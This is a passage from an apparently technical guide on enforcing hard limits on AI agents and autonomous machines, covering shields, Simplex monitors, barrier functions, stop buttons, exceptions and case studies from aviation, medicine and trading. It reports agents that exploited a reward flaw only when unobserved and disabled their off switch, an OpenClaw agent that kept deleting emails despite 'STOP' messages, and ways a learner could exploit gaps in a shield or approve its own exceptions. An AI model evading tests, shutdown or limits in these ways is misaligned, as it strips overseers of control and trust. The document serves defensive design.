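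| Algorithm | Where it chose to work | In the simulation | In reality | Points from its chosen option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Would exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 3 |

The results were the same in all 100 training runs. The evolved policy behaved well when tested and exploited the flaw in the reward when it was not being tested. The paper argues that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low scores, because the overseer catches them every time and so learns that the reward is flawed.

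In a second test, an overseer could interrupt the agent unless the agent first disabled its off switch. Agents trained with Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch, while those trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left it alone. A third test showed a drawback of ignoring overrides. The agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its actions then became random. The Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa agents drank it because their training ignored this damage, just as it ignored the overseer's interruptions. The other two agents avoided it.

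The learner's incentives don't change which actions an exact shield blocks, but they matter when the shield has gaps. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which a learner found inputs that fooled a trained filter on its actions. A learner that gains by avoiding overrides could similarly move towards states where the shield's model is wrong, since the shield may allow high-reward actions there that a correct model would lead it to block. Q-learning is safer in this respect. The paper didn't analyse policy-gradient methods, a widely used family that adjusts the policy directly.

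The proof that Q-learning ignores overrides also requires the learner to experience every action in every state repeatedly. An exact shield violates this condition because it never lets a forbidden action run, so the learner can't find out what that action would lead to. Könighofer and colleagues measured the effect in *Snake*. They trained a more advanced learner in four ways and had each resulting policy play 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one.

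| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, with a penalty for each blocked action | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, with the same penalty | 741 | 925 |

When the researchers removed the shield, the policy that had trained behind an ordinary one did worst because it had never experienced a collision. Penalizing blocked actions during training helped, but not enough to match the policy that had experienced collisions in training. With a shield in place, all four policies won about equally often and none lost a game through a collision.

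## Limiting machines that move

Blocking a payment can leave everything as it was, but a car keeps moving while its gate checks a command, and its fallback is a manoeuvre that takes time and room. Like a shield, the gate must therefore keep the machine out of states in which a violation has become unavoidable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of such a state: a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour.

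The safe states for the water tank's shield were found by going through a list of possible states. A car's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so engineers either describe the safe region with a formula or simulate the fallback while the car is running.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller, which may be a neural network, with a simpler one that engineers have verified. The complex controller normally controls the machine. A monitor switches to the simple controller when the machine reaches the edge of the recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can always keep the machine safe. The Boeing 777 works on this principle, according to *Certified Control* (2021). Its main controller provides highly optimised flight, and a secondary one, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the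 aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

If nobody can write down the recovery region as a formula, the monitor can test each command by simulation:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where the machine would be after following that command for one control interval, say a tenth of a second.
3. From that predicted state, it simulates the simple controller taking over.
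4. If the simulated path obeys the limit all the way and ends somewhere the machine can stay safe indefinitely, the command goes through. Otherwise the simple controller takes over immediately.

Every approved command leaves the machine with a tested escape maneuver, so the monitor can always safely refuse the next command. The maneuver must end in a state where the machine can safely remain. A car can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so it may end by circling in clear air. A spacecraft can settle into an orbit that never crosses another spacecraft's path.

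Verifying the simple backup controller in advance is often the hardest step. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proved that checks during operation can replace it. The backup controller only proposes escape plans, and the monitor accepts a plan only after checking it. If the backup later fails to produce a plan that passes, the machine can follow the last one that did. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

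*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex keeps a machine safe only if the monitor and the safety controller run correctly, and that the original design guards only against faults in the complex controller. If all three share a processor, a crash can stop both controllers at once. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that puts the monitor and the safety controller on a separate chip, which also protects them from malware that has infected the complex controller. A monitor can also fail because it has no data about an obstacle. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore applies the same pairing to perception, using both a learned system and a verifiable one to detect obstacles.

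Designers also have to decide when the complex controller should regain control. If it does so as soon as the danger passes, it may steer the machine straight back toward the safety limit, and control will switch back and forth. Keeping the simple controller in charge until the machine reaches a defined condition avoids this but interrupts the task for longer. Hobbs and colleagues advise against combining the two controllers with a monitor if a simple controller could do the job alone, since a monitor adds cost and more parts that can break.

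### Room to stop

Suppose that a driverless car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed *v*. Its brakes respond after a delay *τ* and then slow it at a rate *b*. To stop, it needs a distance of

*D* = *vτ* + *v*²/(2*b*).

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 5 m/s², the car travels 10 metres before the brakes respond and 40 metres while braking, for a total of 50 metres. On a slippery road that allows only 2.5 m/s², braking takes 80 metres and the total is 90.

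The car also has to allow for obstacles that it hasn't detected yet. If its sensors reach 50 metres, a stalled lorry could be standing at 51, so the stopping distance must never exceed 50 metres, even when the road looks empty. Solving the equation for speed gives the highest safe value:

*v* = *b* (√(*τ*² + 2*D*/*b*) − *τ*).

| Braking the road allows | Distance to stop from 20 m/s | Highest safe speed with 50 m of sensor range |
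|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 50 m | 20 m/s (72 km/h) |
| 2.5 m/s² | 90 m | 14.6 m/s (53 km/h) |
| 1 m/s² (ice) | 210 m | 9.5 m/s (34 km/h) |

A ban on collisions thus becomes a speed limit, which a program can check at every moment. The limit also falls with visibility. If fog cuts the sensors' range to 10 metres, the car may go no faster than 7.8 m/s (28 km/h) on a good road. The European Commission's example of a car that stops operating in low visibility is a simpler version of the same rule.

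All these figures assume that the obstacle stands still. A car coming the other way uses up some of the 50 metres itself.

### Control barrier functions

A Simplex monitor would let the car drive at full speed to the edge of the recovery region and then brake as hard as possible. This is uncomfortable for passengers and wears out the brakes. A control barrier function intervenes gradually instead. It is a formula *h(x)* that is at least zero when the state *x* is safe and negative when it isn't. The filter, as engineers often call this kind of gate, permits a command only if

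d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*,

where *α* is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from danger, *h* is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it can't fall at all. With *α* = 0.5 per second, *h* never falls faster than half its current value per second, so it can approach zero but never cross it.

For the car, a suitable *h* is the gap to the obstacle minus the braking distance:

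*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*).

To allow for the delay, the filter uses the gap and speed that it predicts for half a second later, when a new command will take effect. The gap shrinks at a rate *v*, and an acceleration *a* makes the braking distance grow at a rate *va*/*b*. Putting both into the condition gives

*a* ≤ −*b* + *αbh*/*v*.

The filter then picks the command closest to the proposal from those that meet the condition and that the machine can physically carry out. It does this by minimising (*a* − *a*ₚ)², where *a*ₚ is the proposed acceleration. If acceleration is the only command it can adjust, the filter uses the proposal or the limit, whichever is lower. When it can also adjust steering, the calculation becomes a quadratic program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that software can solve at each control step.

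The table shows the result for a car at a steady 20 m/s whose driving software proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s². The road allows braking of up to 5 m/s², and *α* is 0.5. Each row is a separate situation.

| Gap now | Gap when the command takes effect | *h* | Highest permitted acceleration | Command carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 m | 100 m | 60 m | +2.5 m/s² | +1 m/s² |
| 90 m | 80 m | 40 m | 0 | 0 |
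| 70 m | 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² |
| 50 m | 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

A larger *α* makes the filter intervene later and more sharply. With *α* = 2, the car could still speed up at a gap of 70 metres.

The choice of *h* matters more than the choice of *α*. Subtracting the braking distance from the gap *d* gives a condition that includes the acceleration command, which the filter can adjust. The gap alone would not work, even though a collision happens when it reaches zero, because it changes at a rate of −*v* whatever the accelerator and brakes are doing at that instant. Subtracting the braking distance also ensures that the filter never requires more braking than the car can deliver. At the edge of the safe set, where *h* = 0, it requires exactly 5 m/s², which is the brakes' limit. If the formula required 6 there, the optimisation would have no solution at the point where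 braking was essential.

Finding a good *h* for a complicated machine is hard. Könighofer and colleagues note that no algorithm can compute the least restrictive enforcer for every system with continuous motion. One method they survey uses only linear barrier functions, which are easy to compute but rule out a lot of harmless behaviour.

Once someone has found *h*, the filter works with any controller. The Robotarium, a laboratory where people anywhere can submit code to drive a swarm of small robots, relies on this. Its operators can't verify every submitted program, so they treat the programs as black boxes and filter their commands with barrier functions to prevent collisions, according to Hobbs and colleagues.

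### A correct check with the wrong friction

Suppose that the filter assumes braking of 5 m/s², but wet leaves reduce it to 2.5. The car is doing 20 m/s when an obstacle comes within range of its sensors at 50 metres. The filter calculates that *h* is exactly zero and commands full braking at once. The car covers 10 metres before the brakes respond and brakes over the remaining 40. It reaches the obstacle at

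√(20² − 2 × 2.5 × 40) ≈ 14.1 m/s,

or about 51 km/h. The filter made no error in its arithmetic and issued the right command on time. The guarantee failed because the safe region that the filter had computed was too large. With the weaker braking, the car needed 90 metres to stop, so at 50 metres it was already outside the true safe region. In the notation for gates, the fallback *f(s)* no longer belonged to *P(s)*.

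As with a shield, one remedy is to plan for the worst value in a range instead of a single estimate. Hobbs and colleagues describe barrier functions that stay valid under any disturbance within stated bounds. For a stationary obstacle, the worst case is the weakest braking. If braking deceleration can vary from 2.5 to 5 m/s², a car whose sensors reach 50 metres must never exceed 14.6 m/s, even on a dry road.

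A car that measures friction could go faster when the road is good, but the guarantee would then depend on the measurement. The guarantee also doesn't cover conditions outside the range the car was designed for. A car designed for braking of at least 2.5 m/s² and travelling at 14.6 m/s would hit the obstacle at about 11 m/s on ice.

### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

The US Air Force has run a gate of this type, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on its fighters since 2014. Here the controller is a human pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 went into a dive. As the instructor shouted over the radio for the third time, Auto GCAS took control, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above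 the ground.

Much like a Simplex monitor, Auto GCAS repeatedly simulates the path the aircraft would take if the recovery began now, and compares it with stored terrain data plus a safety buffer. If the path meets the buffered terrain, the system starts the manoeuvre, and it returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground. The F-16 has only one recovery, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull. Other manoeuvres might sometimes work better, but engineers could verify this one in advance, and pilots know it from their training.

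Air Combat Command says that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a crash. To put a number on this, researchers in a 1995 study asked pilots to fly towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers then settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. A recovery is not counted as a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still avoid the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. At 400 knots, an aircraft flies about 300 metres in that time.

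The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions last among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The order makes sense because the system can't prevent collisions if pilots switch it off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so. The system therefore stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and pilots can choose a setting with smaller buffers for low flying.

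Auto GCAS also stays inactive when a subsystem it depends on has failed, which for a software gate would be called failing open. A fail-closed version would be worse, because with a faulty navigation sensor it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery or switch the system off, so Auto GCAS doesn't stop a pilot who is determined to override it. To make it an enforced limit on an AI pilot, engineers would have to deny the AI access to those controls.

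*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the Air Force Research Laboratory, credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The total may have risen since the page was published. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes. The F-35 received the system in 2019, and Aviation Week reports that the Navy will add it to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

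### AI pilots in the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School has rebuilt for experiments. In late 2022, the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began letting machine-learning models fly it. By September 2023, it was flying mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot.

Nobody had verified these models. The Air Current reports that the X-62A relied on "safety trips", a system proven in the late 1990s that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot on board. The upgrade that gave the aircraft enough computing power for AI left the trips unchanged. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that the trips "protect the airplane very, very well" and that every AI flight had counted as low risk, meaning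 no riskier than ordinary flying in an F-16.

Gray helped to run the programme, so this assessment isn't independent, and part of the safety came from the trained pilot in the cockpit. Still, the school could replace the AI as often as it liked without having to prove again that the trips worked. The trips had protected the aircraft from conventional experimental software for more than two decades, and they worked without any information about how a neural network chooses its commands.

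The tests have since become more ambitious. The Aviationist (2026) reported in February on tests of software for evading missiles, again with test pilots aboard who could disengage it. According to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, an AI agent used live infrared data to intercept another aircraft in April. Lockheed Martin (2026), which makes the sensor, reports 27 such intercepts over eight flights. A parallel series of tests in April included improved safety rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by its users.

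DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent had also controlled a standard F-16 fitted with an add-on kit. The pilot can change between human and AI control with a switch. Unlike a safety trip, which acts automatically, the switch helps only if the pilot notices the trouble in time.

The X-62A is getting a new radar and more computing power. InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026) reported in October that the Air Force had planned to select three experiments for fiscal years 2027 and 2028 and had received more than 30 proposals. Safety pilots still fly on board.

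### What the Therac-25 lost

The X-62A kept its safety trips when it was upgraded, but the makers of the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine, removed the equivalent protection. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard investigation of the Therac-25 in 1993.

The machine treated patients with either a weak electron beam or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target in front of the patient. A turntable moved the target in and out of place. If the strong beam came on while the target was out of place, the patient received a massive overdose.

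The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. An interlock prevents two conditions from occurring together, like the mechanism that stops a lift from moving while its doors are open. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, left most of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software that ran the machine. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and at least three died as a result.

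Investigators found two programming errors. In the first, an operator who selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds could leave the machine set up partly for one treatment and partly for the other. The second was in the safety check, which verified the turntable's position only when a counter was not zero. The counter could hold only 256 values, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the software skipped the check. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong place. The check worked whenever it ran, but it did not meet Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor run every time.

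The Therac-20's software contained the first error too. At a teaching hospital, where students often made unusual entries, the error blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers, but nobody was hurt because the hardware prevented the beam from firing. On the Therac-25, the same error injured patients. The eventual repairs included an independent hardware circuit to shut off the beam.

Software can also enforce a limit. Auto GCAS is largely software, and hardware interlocks can jam or wear out. The Therac-20 was safer because its interlocks shared no code with the program they guarded, so an error in one did not disable the other. A separate circuit provides that independence cheaply and is easy to inspect.

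### Standards for AI in safety functions

Civil aviation requires catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would take some 114,000 years to fly that many hours, so flight testing alone cannot show that a neural network meets the requirement. If a small monitor can prevent the catastrophe whatever the network does, engineers mainly have to prove that the monitor works.

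Standards bodies have begun to accept this argument. ASTM International's F3269 was the first standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft. Its first version was based on the Simplex architecture. Hobbs and colleagues write that the second version allows for other filters, which could include barrier functions.

Work on AI in other kinds of machine is less settled. In 2024 ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations, published the technical report TR 5469 on AI and functional safety, the engineering of protective functions such as emergency braking. It covers AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard equipment AI controls. It also sorts AI components by whether existing safety standards can apply to them fully, only with additional methods, or not at all. A technical report gives guidance but sets no requirements, so the two organisations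 took on another document, TS 22440, to set them. For road vehicles, ISO published a separate specification on AI and safety, PAS 8800, in December 2024.

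## Keeping people able to stop the system and change its limits

A company that enforces a limit on an AI agent must still be able to lift it. The limit may be badly chosen, or the gate's facts may be wrong, as they were for the car on wet leaves. People therefore need three powers over the gate, each with a different effect on the permitted set *P(s)*.

| Power | What it does | Who should hold it |
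|---|---|---|
| Stop | The gate carries out the fallback *f(s)*, whatever the system proposes, until somebody restarts it | Anyone who supervises the system or works near it |
| Exception | Adds one action to *P(s)*, once and for a short time | A supervisor who didn't ask for it |
| Rule change | Replaces *P(s)* for all later actions | The owner of the process, together with a second person |

A company can let many people stop the system, because a stop only takes permissions away. An unnecessary stop usually means some lost work. Exceptions and rule changes allow actions that the gate would have blocked, so anyone who can make them can undo the protection. Restarting a stopped agent also gives permissions back, so it needs authority similar to that for making exceptions or changing rules.

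Loosening a limit should require more approval than tightening it. One manager can safely lower the customer support agent's refund cap from €1,000 to €500 a day, but raising it to €2,000 should take two people. The agent itself may stop its own work or tighten its own limits, as ActPlane allows, but it should have no way to loosen them.

### Stop commands that the model has to read

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, lost control of an agent that was deleting her emails. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs an agent on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Willison (2026) reproduces her account. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to condense the conversation,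 and she says the agent lost her instruction in the process.

Yue was on her phone when the deletions began. At 6:00 pm she asked what was going on. Over the next three minutes she typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept running commands. She had to run to her Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb", and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that she ended the program there.

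Her first instruction was an advisory limit, and her stop messages seem to have been advisory too. OpenClaw's *Command queue*, as it stood in May, says that an ordinary message that arrives while the agent is working waits until the current tool calls finish, then joins the model's input for the next step. If the February version worked the same way, the model received "STOP OPENCLAW" as ordinary input that it could follow or ignore.

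OpenClaw does have a stop command that bypasses the model. Its software compares each message with a list of phrases and aborts the run if one matches. Version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after Willison's post, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list (OpenClaw, 2026), though the release notes don't mention Yue. According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, all three of Yue's messages would now stop the run.

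However, the phrase has to be the whole message. "Stop deleting my emails" isn't on the list, so by default it would still go to the model as guidance. According to the documentation, users should ask the agent to end any program it has left running in the background, so that part of the stop depends on the agent again.

A stop path that doesn't need the agent's cooperation could work like this:

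1. A button sends a signal to the gate by a route that doesn't pass through the model.
2. The gate refuses every further action by the agent and its sub-agents.
3. The harness cancels the agent's credentials, so scripts that are already running can't use them.
4. The operating system ends every program that the agent started, and removes any it scheduled for later.
5. A separate program, with credentials of its own, brings unfinished work to a safe state.

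The stop button must be within reach of the person who needs it, which for Yue meant on her phone, and out of the agent's reach. In Langlois and Everitt's tests, agents trained with some algorithms disabled their off switch when they could.

Even a perfect stop signal can't recall an action the gate has already let through. If a single command deletes 500 emails, a stop that arrives a moment later may save none of them. If the gate allows at most 20 deletions per command and runs one command at a time, a stop limits further loss to 20 emails.

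A remote stop button also has to work when the connection fails. One solution is for a server outside the agent's machine to grant permission for only 60 seconds at a time. If the server stops renewing the permission, or the network fails, the gate switches to the fallback within a minute.

### Halting in the wrong place

A stop button that simply cuts the power can cause the accident it was meant to prevent. Imagine a driverless car at 120 km/h on a motorway bend with a radius of 750 metres. Somebody presses stop, the driving computer shuts down and the wheels return to straight ahead. After *x* metres, the car has drifted from its curved path by about

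*x*²/(2 × 750) metres.

If it had 85 centimetres to spare on each side of its lane, it crosses the line after 36 metres, or 1.1 seconds.

Braking in the lane is better, but at 5 m/s² the car needs 111 metres to stop and then stands still in fast traffic. The button should instead make the car slow down, pull onto the hard shoulder, stop and only then switch off. Since the driving computer may be the faulty part, a simpler controller has to be able to do this, as in the Simplex architecture.

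Software can also be stopped partway through an action. Suppose an agent is moving €5,000 between two of a company's accounts, and someone stops it after the first bank has taken the money but before the second has received it. The €5,000 is now in neither account. Ending the agent's program makes things worse, because nothing is left to complete the transfer.

The usual remedy is to record the whole transfer before the first step. After a stop, a recovery program reads the record and either completes the payment or reverses it. The recovery program may crash and restart, so each transfer needs a unique number that lets the banks process it only once. Otherwise the second attempt could pay another €5,000.

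In both cases the right fallback depends on when the stop arrives, so designers have to work out, for each stage of the system's work, what would happen if it ended there. They may still want a second control that cuts everything off at once, for use if the orderly stop fails.

### Exceptions that end by themselves

Say that a customer is owed a refund of €1,400, but the support agent's cap is €1,000 per customer per day. Somebody could raise the cap for the afternoon, but then every customer could receive more. A narrower method is to give the gate a second condition. It allows a refund of *v* euros to customer *k* if

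*n(k, d)* + *v* ≤ 1,000, or an unused and unexpired exception names *k* and *v*.

An employee requests the exception, and a manager approves it until six o'clock that evening. The gate marks it as used when the refund goes through.

This protects the cap only if the agent, the employee and the manager have separate identities. An agent that works in a browser where the manager is logged in can approve its own request, and the gate can't distinguish that approval from the manager's. The manager should confirm on a device that the agent can't operate, such as a phone. The request should also show facts from the company's records, because an agent that has misunderstood the case will repeat the mistake in its summary.

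Requiring two people to approve lifting the limit prevents a careless or dishonest employee from doing it alone. This fails if the second person approves out of habit. A second person may also be unavailable at night, so a company can let one person grant a one-hour exception if the software immediately alerts the others.

Every exception belongs in a log that neither the agent nor the people making exceptions can edit. The log should show who requested the exception, who approved it, why, and whether anyone used it. The log doesn't prevent exceptions, but if managers approve ten a week for the same reason, the process owner can see that the limit is wrong.

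US brokers already work under similar expectations. *Market Access Rule*, a guidance page from FINRA, which oversees them, recommends that firms approve and document temporary increases in a limit, then restore the original value. Staff who release an order after a warning should record why, and a supervisor should separately review whether the reasons were good.

### Warnings that a trader could dismiss

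Citigroup's London trading business had both strong and weak limits on 2 May 2022, when a trader set out to sell US$58 million of a basket of shares. The trader entered 58 million as the number of units instead of their value. Each unit was worth about US$7,684, so the software created orders for US$444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a field on the screen should have revealed the mistake by displaying the total value. The field's price feed was down that morning, so the software used a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader had expected that number and carried on. Other fields on the same screen displayed the correct total.

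The order system then applied two kinds of limit: hard blocks, which cancel an order and which no trader can override, and soft blocks, which display a warning that the trader can dismiss. A single pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the 711 came from hard blocks and the rest from soft ones. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings with one click, then clicked "OK" on a final screen that showed a total of about US$196 billion.

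| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader enters the basket | 349 | US$444bn |
| Hard blocks cancel | 58 | US$248bn |
| The trader sends on, past the soft warnings | 291 | US$196bn |
| The trading system rejects | 7 | US$7bn |
| Automatic controls suspend during trading | 242 | US$163bn |
| Still free to trade | 42 | US$24.6bn |

The trading program spread its sales over the day, which limited the damage. The trader noticed the error and cancelled the orders 14 minutes after sending them, but by then Citigroup had sold US$1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost US$48 million. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the PRA £33,880,000.

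The hard blocks worked, but they applied to each company's shares separately, cancelling any order above US$2 billion or 200 million shares. London had no hard block on the total value of a basket, although Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. The FCA concluded that a similar block in London would have cancelled every order. London had a soft limit of US$100 million on baskets, which was triggered, but without the price feed the warning showed only that the total could not be found.

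The team that normally watched these trades was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't pass on 284 alerts about oversized orders. Another team emailed about the error 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

Staff had also weakened an automatic control that suspended trading in a share if its price had moved by 5% since the order. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, they raised the limit to 15%, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident more than two years later. An expiry date on the increase would have returned the limit to 5% unless somebody decided otherwise.

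A soft block is an advisory limit if the AI agent can dismiss it. If only a person can dismiss it, the block holds against the agent, but its effectiveness depends on that person still paying attention at the 711th warning.

### Why brokers must hold the controls

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has ruled on who may set such limits. Some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, and simply trusted the customers' assurances that they had suitable limits. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) calculates that a faulty trading program with this access, sending 1,000 orders a second for 300 shares each at US$20 a share, would place US$720 million of orders in two minutes.

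The resulting regulation, Rule 15c3-5, requires limits that act before an order reaches the market and that stay under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker is legally responsible for every trade made in its name, so the SEC wanted only the broker to be able to adjust the limits. It also feared that customers who built the controls would "in effect, police themselves". A broker may buy the software from another company, but that company must be independent of the customer.

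Customers can still add stricter limits of their own. A broker may also assign certain regulatory checks to a customer that is a registered broker and is better placed to make them, as long as the first broker keeps reviewing how well the checks work. The SEC kept the requirement despite one firm's objection that the delay from an independent system "could destroy the business model" of some traders.

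An AI agent is in the same position as such a customer, because a looser limit makes its task easier.

The rule was already in force when Knight Capital, a large US broker, had the best-known failure of the kind it was meant to prevent. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure to a software update. Before 1 August 2012, a technician installed new trading code on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth, and no second person checked the work. That server still had an old function that could no longer detect when an order was complete, and the update reused the setting that switched this function on.

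When the market opened, that server kept sending orders for trades Knight had already made. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes. It eventually lost more than US$460 million, or about US$10 million for each minute the system ran.

Knight had a limit of US$2 million on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. The firm ended up buying about US$3.5 billion of some shares and selling US$3.15 billion of others. Its monitoring screen showed the growing positions without the limits, so staff had to remember the limits.

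It also had no procedure for halting the system. Technicians looked for the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began to malfunction in the same way. The SEC found that the staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. For software that loses US$10 million a minute, that guidance should name someone who can disconnect it before anyone knows the cause.

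Knight agreed to pay US$12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

### When the machine overrules people

The Boeing 737 MAX had the opposite fault, an automatic function that people couldn't easily overrule. The function, MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

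On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor gave false readings. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

The pilots could stop MCAS with switches on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after they released them. A separate pair of cutoff switches disabled it completely. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, though, and the Lion Air crew didn't use the cutoff switches. The Ethiopian crew did, but those switches also disabled the electric motor they needed to bring the nose back up, and they couldn't do it with the hand-operated wheel at that speed.

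A gate that acts on wrong data is more dangerous when it forces an action than when it blocks one. A refund gate with a wrong balance delays a payment, whereas MCAS with a wrong angle flew the aircraft towards the ground. Before the 737 MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare the readings from both sensors and switch off if they disagree. It now acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it can't push the nose down further than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the column.

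Human pilots need an override like the one in Auto GCAS, because the system may be wrong and there is no time to ask anyone on the ground.

### How limits wear away

When people can switch off a control, they tend to do so. In June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, according to Anthropic. By then, 62% of users had either used that mode or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, which can run almost anything on a computer. About half of the users of the command-line version had written their own rules to allow shell commands, and these rules were often broad enough to cover any program in a given language.

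Some of these people may have bypassed every check because they were working on a disposable virtual machine, where little is at risk. The figures don't show how many sessions ran on one. But frequent interruptions also lead people to bypass checks. Anthropic reports that Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because tired engineers were starting to bypass permission checks altogether.

Users do push back when they have something substantial to judge. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but 3% of its requests to run a single action. Plans may contain more mistakes, but the difference is some reason to ask people about a few large decisions instead of many small ones.

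Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers from 14 August, which removes most of the prompts. The classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. A user who wants such an action must run the command personally or leave auto mode. Running it personally is better because it makes an exception for only one command, whereas switching to bypass mode also removes the checks on everything that follows. Administrators can add prohibitions that apply even when a user asks for the action.

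How easy it should be to lift a limit depends on what happens while people wait. A customer can wait an hour for a refund, so an exception can require two people and a written reason. A pilot has seconds, so the override has to be immediate, even though a pilot will sometimes use it wrongly. People should be able to stop the system quickly in every case, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that they be able to stop high-risk systems.

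Where waiting is acceptable, a high hard limit with smaller soft limits inside it often works better than a single limit. After its loss, Citigroup set a hard block in London on baskets above US$4 billion. That is almost 70 times what the trader meant to sell, so the block won't catch every mistake, but it will rarely interfere with normal work, and traders have little reason to campaign against it.

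The support agent could have the same arrangement. A manager could lift the €1,000 cap for one customer, but it would take two people to change the hard cap of €5,000 a day on all refunds. If staff kept reaching the hard cap, the company should raise it openly and set a date when the increase ends unless somebody renews it.

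## Testing whether the constraint holds

Once the support agent's refund cap is running, the company will want to claim that the agent cannot refund any customer more than €1,000 a day. The claim covers every output the agent could produce, which is too many to test. But the proof for an exact gate reduces the claim to a few assumptions about the machinery, which engineers can check separately. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Headley and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of argument a dependability case, a collection of different sorts of evidence that a system is correct.

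| Assumption | Meaning for the refund cap | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Every route is covered | No refund leaves except through the gate | With the gate switched off, no route pays a refund |
| The checker is intact | The agent can't change the gate's program, limit or counter | Attempts from the agent's own account fail |
| The inputs are true | The counter matches the refunds paid, and the clock is right | The counter agrees with the bank's records, even after crashes and simultaneous requests |
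| The rule matches the intention | "Customer" and "day" mean what the company had in mind | The process owner approved worked examples, and the gate decides them correctly |
| The fallback works | A refusal or a breakdown moves no money | The bank's records show no payment after either |

If a row has no evidence, the company is taking it on trust. The company should also word the claim in terms of accounts rather than people, since the gate can't identify people.

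### Five tests, in order

The tests belong on a copy of the system, with dummy customers and a test account at the payment service.

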